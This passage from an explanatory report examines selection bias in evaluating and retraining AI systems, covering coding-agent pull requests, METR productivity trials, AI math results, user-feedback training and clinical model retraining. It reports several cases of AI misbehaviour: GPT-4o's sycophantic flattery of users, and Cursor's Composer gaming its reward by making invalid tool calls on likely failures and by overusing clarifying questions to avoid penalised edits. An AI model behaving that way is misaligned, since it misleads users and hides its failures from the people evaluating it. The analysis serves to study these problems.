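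Conversely, a recorded approval may not have come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. Over two weeks in October 2026, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main code, not counting those from automated bots, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but nobody recorded which.

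### After the merge

Researchers have therefore started to track what happens to code after it is merged. The clearest sign of trouble is a revert, which undoes the whole change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the rate of humans' and Devin's at about 1.3 times the rate of humans'. The other three agents' revert rates were indistinguishable from humans'. But counting reverts misses bugs that nobody notices and bugs that someone fixes with a later change.

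*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of a pull request needing a later fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans.

Counts of bug fixes can overstate the bugs AI introduces if people who use AI do more of everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested for this at one company. Within a week of an AI-labeled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which earlier bugs shouldn't cause. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the extra fixes are weak evidence of extra bugs. The study could not link fixes to particular files, so it might have missed a real difference.

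Other studies measure how long merged lines last before someone changes them. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 215 projects until the end of 2025. The results depend on whether each pull request or each line counts equally:

| Share of lines modified | Each pull request counts once | Each line counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24.1% | 23.3% |
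| Devin | 38.0% | 23.6% |

Devin's code looks less durable than human code in the first column but more durable in the second because its large pull requests changed less than its small ones, and a single pull request contributed 41.6% of its lines.

The same researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), repeated the comparison in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. Code from the four agents other than Devin, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under most analysis choices. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed people changing its code sooner than human code, but only if each line counted as independent evidence. Lines in one project often change together, and after the researchers allowed for that, only three of the 22 comparisons showed this difference, no more than chance would produce.

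How long code lasts doesn't reliably show whether it is correct, since a faulty line can survive because nobody uses it, and people change good code to add features. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, therefore compared why people changed agents' and humans' code. Agents' code needed about as much maintenance overall, but significantly more of that maintenance corrected faults. Rahman and colleagues found that this result depends on how researchers classify the reasons for changes. Xia and Miller also found that the maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher for every 10-point increase in the share of a project's changes that weren't reviewed. Projects with less review may differ in other ways, but the finding fits the idea that reviewers keep out some faulty code.

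If they do, an agent's record after merging depends partly on its reviewers, just as accuracy among accepted recommendations depends on the users. Researchers could avoid this by running the same kinds of tests on an audit sample of merged and rejected pull requests. Peralta and colleagues sampled both groups but relied on the comments, test results and edits already on record, so a third of the rejections remained unexplained.

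## Choosing which tasks to give the AI

A coding agent's pull requests cover only the tasks that someone chose to give it. This choice comes before the AI recommends anything, as when drivers turn on self-steering only on easy roads. People tend to use AI where they expect it to help most, which can make its measured benefit too high or too low, depending on where the data come from.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, and the programmer can tell which are which.

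| | Low-gain tasks | High-gain tasks | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60 | 40 | 23% |
| Trial, with half of the high-gain tasks withheld | 60 | 20 | 16% |
| Usage logs | 0 | 40 | 50% |

In the trial, a coin flip decides whether the programmer may use AI on each task. The programmer doesn't want to risk doing high-gain tasks by hand, so they keep half of those tasks out of the trial. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the remaining 80 tasks, but the trial has no data on the 20 left out. The usage logs lack the lower-gain tasks instead, because the programmer brings only the high-gain ones to the AI.

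The trial's error can grow as AI improves. If a better model saves 90% on the high-gain tasks and the programmer withholds 30 of them, the true average rises from 23% to 39%, but the trial's result rises only from 16% to 17%.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

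The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%.

METR fixed the tasks before randomly assigning which ones allowed AI. This avoids a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without getting more work done. But the developers still chose which tasks to list, and METR asked for tasks of at most two hours. Becker and colleagues also note that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to join the study.

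### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

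AI seems to have saved time in the second trial, but both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI than they did in early 2025, but considers these data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

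METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI for half their tasks. METR believes higher expectations of AI mattered more. The pay and the tools both changed between the trials, so the two causes can't be separated from the results alone.

Other tasks dropped out after the coin flip because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short and AI's advantage too small. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report their time, because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running.

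METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up. This assumes that the developers correctly predicted which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial is a reason for caution, because developers in it expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. But people can misjudge AI's average effect and still know which tasks benefit more.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

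The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, so it doesn't show how much work is missing. If the new developers withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time that work took, the overall time saving would be about 13% instead of 4%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), reanalyzed the public data to see whether AI's effect varied between tasks. AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

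That difference fits METR's explanation, but it is weak evidence. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because higher cutoffs gave a larger difference, and did not estimate its uncertainty. AI can save an hour only on a task that takes more than an hour, so the difference may reflect task length more than developers' ability to predict where AI helps.

TFD also estimated a 25% saving for the developer who benefited most. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the observed data, which gave an overall saving of 20%. That one developer's result gets half the weight in this calculation. TFD presents the calculation as a rough way to explore the possible bias, not as a best guess.

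### Alternatives to the trial

METR lists six other ways to measure AI's effect on productivity:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Developers may be more willing to work without AI | Expensive, and covers only a short period |
| Records of AI use | Cover a lot of real work | Leave out tasks that people do without AI |
| Surveys | Cheap and broad | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
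| One fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | The task may not represent ordinary work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Easy to repeat | Don't measure how much AI helps a person |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse to join, and the results are less precise |

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had already used a fixed task with 96 engineers at Google in *How much does AI impact development speed?* AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The researchers caution that the effect may differ with other tools or at other times.

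METR has since piloted a version in which everyone gets AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so people who dislike doing so had no reason to stay away. But the pilot measures only the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 on a single task.

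METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent some kinds of user. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in the first trial.

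### The tasks in usage logs

METR (2026) tested whether logs could replace trials, using 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the actual time, depending on the person.

METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on how much more productive the staff became, partly because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much work done that day.

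AI also changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer starts writing eight a day along with the four documents. The old set of tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The new set would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the engineer's work is between 33% and 50%.

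The gap is much wider when people do some tasks only because AI makes them so easy. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". In a check of eight pull requests from its transcripts, about half were work the staff member wouldn't have done without AI.

The same problem affects estimates based on the amount of code people write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that researchers now get about 2.8 times as much done (the square root of eight). Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and the true figure could be lower if much of the new code is verbose or barely useful.

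A broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on the company's internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

### Success rates on tasks that people chose

Task selection also raises the success rates that companies calculate from logs. In one of its Economic Index reports, Anthropic used Claude to assess conversations from November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Claude.ai, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. The figure was about 3.5 hours for customers who accessed the model through their own software, and two hours in METR's tests, which use a fixed set of tasks.

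Anthropic points out that users bring Claude tasks they are more confident it can do. Users can also split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

The odds rule shows how large the effect of selection could be. Suppose an AI could do 30% of all ten-hour tasks, and people are three times as likely to bring it a task it can do as one it can't. The odds of success would triple from 3:7 to 9:7, so the success rate in the logs would be 56%.

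Comparing models by their logged success rates can also be misleading. Anthropic (2026) found that users chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for tasks that usually earn higher wages. If those tasks are harder, Opus could have a lower success rate than a weaker model even if Opus would do better on every task. More experienced users also had more success, so a company's success rate could rise without any change to the AI. A fairer test would give each model the same random sample of people's tasks, including tasks people would normally do themselves.

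### Mathematical successes without the failures

Reports of AI successes in mathematics often leave out the failed attempts. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". These failures don't make a correct proof any less correct, but without knowing the number of attempts, nobody can tell how likely AI is to solve the next problem or what that would cost.

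*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, lists 50 results on open problems but treats them as examples of what people claim, not as a count of what AI has solved. Volunteers keep a wiki of AI work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the wiki doesn't give the number of problems attempted and mixes full solutions with partial and incorrect ones.

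Some projects do report how many problems they tried. *From Solvers to Research* describes the first one below, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the others:

| Problems attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open | 5 with apparently new solutions | 0.7% |
| 353 Erdős statements written in a form that a computer can check | 9 | 2.5% |
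| 68 difficult Erdős conjectures (FrontierMath Erdős) | 2 by the best of five models | 3% |
| 10 problems from mathematicians' own research (First Proof) | 7 by at least one of four AI systems | 70% |

The screening of 700 conjectures also found eight that were already solved. The shares do not measure progress over time, because the projects used different AI systems and the problems varied widely in difficulty.

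Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of conjectures before testing and gave each model one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. The proof checker Lean verified every solution. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

They then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and the total solved rose to five conjectures. One was a problem Erdős posed in 1931. The model solved two of the five every time it tried, but two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, produced no solution.

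The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. Someone who saw only the successful attempts would greatly underestimate the cost of solving such problems.

Even when every attempt is counted, the success rate depends on which problems were chosen. Bloom chose difficult and interesting problems that were still open in August 2026. By then, AI had solved some famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, so those were ineligible. The 3% is therefore a success rate on problems that earlier attempts by people and AI had failed to solve, and AI can probably solve a larger share of all Erdős's major problems.

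## Retraining on the choices users made

Developers use records of people's choices to train AI systems as well as to measure them. A selection effect in those records can then change what the next model does. It can enter the training data in three ways:

- The developer keeps only the recommendations that people followed.
- The developer keeps all of them, but labels the followed ones good and the rejected ones bad.
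- The developer trains on what happened afterwards, although some outcomes changed because people acted on the old model's predictions.

In the example with 1,000 recommendations, the user followed 720 correct ones and 60 wrong ones. If the developer keeps only these 780, 7.7% of the training examples are wrong, compared with 20% of all recommendations. A model trained to imitate the 780 will probably improve. But the developer loses the 80 correct recommendations that the user rejected and all examples of mistakes that the user caught.

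If acceptance is the label, the 60 wrong recommendations the user accepted count as good and the 80 correct ones the user rejected count as bad, so 14% of the labels are wrong. Suppose the next model learns to predict this user's choices perfectly and shows only what the user would accept. It will show the same 780 recommendations the user accepted before, with an acceptance rate of 100% and an accuracy of 92.3%. That is much better than 80%, but training on these labels can't remove the 60 mistakes the user didn't notice.

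The gain also depends on the user. The user with selective adherence accepted 780 recommendations too, but followed correct and wrong ones at the same rate, 78%. A third of that user's labels are therefore wrong (156 wrong recommendations count as good and 176 correct ones as bad). A model that learned these choices perfectly would still be right only 80% of the time.

Collecting more data doesn't fix such labels, because the errors follow people's habits. Suppose the 80 correct suggestions that a programmer rejected all used an unfamiliar code library. The next model will learn that suggestions with this library are bad, and ten times as much data would only reinforce this error. Once the new model stops suggesting the library, later logs will contain nothing that could correct the mistake. If the wrong labels were scattered at random, most labels for each kind of suggestion would still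 be right, and a large dataset would show which kinds were good.

### Exposure bias

Systems that recommend films or products have a related problem called exposure bias. People can choose only from what the system shows them, so an item it rarely shows gets few clicks, even if many people would like it. If the developer retrains the system on those clicks, it may show the item even less.

Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 users. It shows a thriller to 900 of them and a documentary to 100, chosen at random. Of the people who see each film, 40% like the thriller and 60% like the documentary:

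| | Shown to | Likes | Each like counts | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 900 | 360 | 1.11 times | 400 |
| Documentary | 100 | 60 | 10 times | 600 |

The thriller received six times as many likes as the documentary. Inverse-probability weighting divides each like by the chance that the user saw the film, which is 0.9 for the thriller and 0.1 for the documentary. The weighted totals estimate how many likes each film would have received if the service had shown both to everyone. The developer can use the same weights for the examples in training. The earlier audit sample also used this method, counting each checked case as several cases in the log.

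Weighting becomes unreliable when users have only a small chance of seeing an item. If only ten people had seen the documentary, each like would count 100 times, and two lucky extra likes would add 200 to the total.

Weighting cannot correct for recommendations that had no chance of being shown, because users made no choices about them. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. When the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Programmers may have wanted some of the hidden suggestions, but weighting their recorded choices cannot reveal which ones.

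### Who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down

Weighting also fails if the chance of seeing a response depends on something the developer doesn't know. Chatbot ratings have this problem because a user's decision to rate an answer often depends on whether it was good.

Suppose a chatbot gives 600 good answers and 400 bad ones. Users rate 5% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, giving 30 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. Only 27% of the ratings are positive, although 60% of the answers were good. The developer can see that users rated 11% of all answers, but giving every rating the same weight leaves the share at 27%. Weighting each thumbs up by 20 and each thumbs down by 5 would recover the correct share, but the developer would need to know how many answers were good to calculate those weights. The same 110 ratings could come from a chatbot whose answers were good 27% of the time and whose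 users rated good and bad answers equally often.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. They treated those scores as the truth, grouped the answers by topic, and made simulated users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. The estimate from the raw ratings was 26.2%, and weighting by each topic's response rate raised it only to 37.9%. When the chance of a rating depended on the topic alone, the weighted estimate was off by 0.2 percentage points.

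Morandi and Viswanathan's own method assumes that users rate around 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones. It estimated 54.8%, with a range of 38% to 72%. They argue that any operator can read these response rates off a dashboard, but a dashboard shows how many people clicked each button, not what share of satisfied users clicked. The assumed rates were also close to those in the simulation, so the method could do worse on a real product. Their aim was to measure quality, but anyone training a model on such ratings lacks the same information.

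Feedback within conversations is also uneven. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified users' messages to chatbots and found that 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback. After the fifth turn, these repeated attempts made up 83% of messages. People who get a good answer probably tend to leave or ask about something else, so late feedback comes mostly from people who still don't have what they want.

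A lack of feedback therefore isn't a sign of dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying text. Users often copy a good factual answer, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, whether they like it or not. A developer who counted copying as approval and not copying as disapproval would train the model to treat conversational replies as bad.

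### Showing some items at random

A developer can give every item a chance of being shown by randomly showing a few that would otherwise be hidden. The filter that Mozannar and colleagues tested on Copilot data would have hidden 529 of every 1,000 suggestions, and programmers had accepted 8.7% of those. If the assistant showed a random 5% of the hidden suggestions, programmers would see about 26 more per 1,000, accepting about two and rejecting about 24. Each of the 26 would count 20 times in training because it had a one-in-20 chance of being shown.

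Showing two dozen unwanted suggestions to find out what the filter hides does little harm. The harm is much greater when the test requires making a loan that the borrower may not repay, or withholding a warning in a hospital.

Showing recommendations at random corrects only for what people had a chance to see. If programmers reject correct code because they don't know the library it uses, showing them more such code will produce more wrong labels. The developer would need to test some of the rejected code to find out whether the labels are wrong.

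### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

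OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among their measures, so the test could easily share the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and has since said it would add one.

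The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI initially thought each change may have contributed. Still, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Better weighting would probably not have solved this, because even ratings from every user on every answer would have favored flattery if people liked being flattered. As with the 60 wrong recommendations in the worked example, people approved of something that was bad for them, and only a check that didn't depend on their approval could have revealed the problem.

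### Cursor's reward for accepted code

Cursor trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, directly on acceptances. In a simplified example from Jackson and colleagues, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then:

```
0.75 × chance of acceptance − 0.25 × chance of rejection
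    = chance of acceptance − 0.25
```

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which is consistent with a reward that penalizes rejected suggestions. The simplified reward doesn't depend on whether the code works. In the worked example, it would be 0.75 for each of the 60 wrong suggestions the user accepted and −0.25 for each of the 80 correct ones the user rejected.

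Each update also changes which suggestions people see, so old logs are a poor guide to how users will respond to the new model. Cursor therefore releases new versions frequently and trains each one on responses to that version. Jackson and colleagues report that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

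But two problems arose because the model could influence which of its failures counted. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying the task has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

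The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never discouraged the model from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the remaining edits might have thought the model was improving.

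Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a model trains on real users, because people trying to get work done will notice them. That seems right for broken tool calls and missing edits. The argument is less convincing for hidden bugs, and also for sycophancy, since the users who tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update liked it.

### Feedback in the user's own words

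*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes users' comments in conversations as useful for understanding users but noisy as training data. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this underrates the comments. They asked a large and a small model to improve flawed answers, with and without feedback, and a third model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

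| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, errors planted by the researchers | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, errors planted by the researchers | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The evidence from planted errors is more reliable in one respect, because human checkers mostly agreed with the judge on those errors but only weakly on the real conversations. However, the model that planted the errors also gave the feedback on them, so that feedback always identified a real fault, while feedback from users may not.

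Don-Yehiya and colleagues think earlier studies undervalued feedback because those studies used a language model as the judge between revisions made with and without feedback. In the real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on this judge could discard feedback that was improving the answers.

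Even useful feedback may not suit the training of a model that everyone uses. The researchers had another model check which comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected only 47.9%. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been fine. Treating that comment as a general correction would push the model towards vegan recipes for everyone.

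### When false alarms come true

Hospitals can use patient outcomes instead of approval as training labels, but treatment alters some of those outcomes. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies how self-fulfilling predictions affect retraining. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctor responds with palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die. The next model is then trained on a record in which the wrong prediction looks correct.

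They simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays, of which about 10% ended in death:

1. They trained a model and set its cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors.
2. They ran it on new patients and changed some of the flagged survivors' outcomes to death. With full trust in the model, they changed all of them.
3. They retrained the model on the altered records and reset the cutoff to flag 20% of recorded survivors.
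4. They tested the new model on unaltered records, then repeated the process.

When users fully trusted the model, it flagged more and more survivors, yet the AUC of one type of model stayed about the same. The AUC measures only how a model ranks patients, and that ranking hardly changed even as the cutoff moved to include healthier people, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

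In another comparison, a model updated every year on unaltered records did better than one that stayed fixed after 1997. But when false alarms changed the records, the fixed model did better. Training only on recent data, which helps a model adapt to changes in a hospital, made false alarms increase faster. They increased more slowly if doctors trusted the model less.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and full trust is an extreme assumption. Among 1,000 such patients, about 100 die and the first model wrongly flags 180 survivors. If all 180 also died, deaths would almost triple, and a hospital would surely notice. The same process could go unnoticed if false alarms only occasionally caused a death.

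The best remedy the researchers tried was to leave every newly flagged patient out of the training data, which worked nearly as well as removing only the false labels. They also considered adding randomness to the decisions, but thought clinicians would lose trust in a model that gave different predictions for similar patients.

### When prevented deaths look like false alarms

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the opposite problem, in which doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the predicted death. A model retrained on the resulting records can rate similar patients as low risk, as Lenert and colleagues had warned. The study used data from 130,000 patients and appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023.

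In one simulation, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the published version, gives the loss of specificity after one retraining as 9% to 39%. Most of the decline came in the first one or two rounds of retraining.

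These losses are surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. Suppose 100 patients would die and the model correctly flags 90. Preventing 5% of those deaths changes only four or five records. The loss grew with the number of deaths prevented, but much less than proportionally. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% with no prevented deaths, 48% when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and 41% when they prevented 50%.

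Another part of the simulation may explain some of the initial drop. Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe. Such deaths are hard to predict, but the researchers required the model to keep catching 90% of all deaths, so it may have had to flag many more survivors.

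Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury to prevent some injuries, which also prevented some deaths. The researchers then trained a new model to predict death. In its training data, 18 of 1,074 deaths had become survivals, and its specificity was 58% instead of 63%. A hospital could therefore have this problem the first time it builds a model, if it already uses a related one.

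Giving the model data on which patients had received care because of a prediction, or removing those patients from the training data, did not fully repair the damage in either simulation. Removal also requires the hospital to know which predictions clinicians acted on. Without a record of this, the hospital might have to remove every flagged patient, leaving few examples of the outcome the model is meant to predict.

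### What happened after 100 real alerts

Both simulations had to assume how often predictions change outcomes. In a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues measured clinicians' responses to CHARTwatch. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used this model since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate.

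The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts after 100 consecutive alerts. They classed 36 alerts as expected; clinicians agreed with another 30 and disagreed with the remaining 34. Whether clinicians agreed was associated with what they did next. If expected alerts added little and clinicians ignored alerts they disagreed with, only about 30 of the 100 had much chance of changing a patient's care.

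Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining. In the setting closest to what they had observed, an alert prevented deterioration about 10% of the time. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. If each retraining lowered the AUC by 1%, for example, an AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.65 after 20 retrainings.

This result supports the direction of the effect in Vaid and colleagues' simulations but not its size, since they found a 9.5% drop in AUC after one retraining with only half that rate of prevention. It is weaker evidence about the false alarms that Adam and colleagues studied, because CHARTwatch's alerts prompt more care. The AUC might also not reflect a rise in false alarms, as happened in Adam and colleagues' simulation. The poster used 100 real alerts but no real retraining, so it doesn't show how a retrained model would perform on the wards.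 The study does not seem to have appeared as a full journal article.

The researchers also tried removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate from the retraining data, since the alert might have saved them, and concluded that this may help. But it also removes the false alarms. In the earlier septic shock example, the model flagged 100 patients whose risk without treatment was 40%, and 24 went into shock after clinicians treated most of them. Retraining on all 100 would give an estimated risk of 24%. Removing the 76 who did not go into shock would leave only the 24 who did, for an estimate of 100%. Records from before the model's launch would reduce this error, and the model might still rank patients well, but its risk estimates could be far too high.

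A hospital that randomly withholds some predictions could retrain on those cases instead, though it might take several years to collect enough of them if the model predicts a rare outcome.

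## Incident counts when people catch the errors first

Regulators, insurers and the public rarely see the records that developers use for retraining. They mostly learn about an AI system's errors from incident reports, for example of a crash or of a wrong drug dose that reached a patient. An error becomes a reported incident only if the person supervising the AI misses it, it causes harm, and someone reports the harm. The number of reports is therefore a product:

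```
reports = exposure
          × AI error rate
          × share of errors that people miss
          × share of missed errors that cause harm
          × share of harmful errors that someone reports
```

Exposure is the number of uses, miles or decisions in which an incident could have happened. Here is an example in which every missed error causes harm:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
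| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI errors | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Errors that people miss | 1,000 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Reports (10% of missed errors) | 100 | 200 |

The AI made half as many errors, but incident reports doubled because the share of errors that people missed quadrupled. This could happen if automation bias grew as the system improved. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, since it could also mean that fewer people used the system or that people stopped reporting incidents.

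### From supervised to unsupervised use

A low incident count under supervision doesn't show that an AI is ready to work without it, because the count leaves out the errors that supervisors caught. Without supervisors, reports in the example would rise from 100 to 2,000 for the first year's system and from 200 to 1,000 for the second year's, so the second system would be safer to leave unsupervised even though it had more incidents under supervision.

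To predict the number of incidents under unsupervised use, an analyst would have to divide the supervised count by the share of errors that people miss, which an incident count doesn't include. The prediction would also be accurate only if missed and caught errors were equally dangerous. People might instead watch most closely for dangerous errors. If only 10% of the 1,000 missed errors in the first year cause harm, while half of the 19,000 caught ones would have, supervised use leads to 100 harmful errors and unsupervised use to 9,600. Dividing 100 by the 5% of errors missed would have predicted only 2,000.

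### Autopilot on the freeway

Supervised driving is a good test case because cars automatically record both crashes and miles. In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed while the driver watches. Between July 2018 and March 2021, these cars had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

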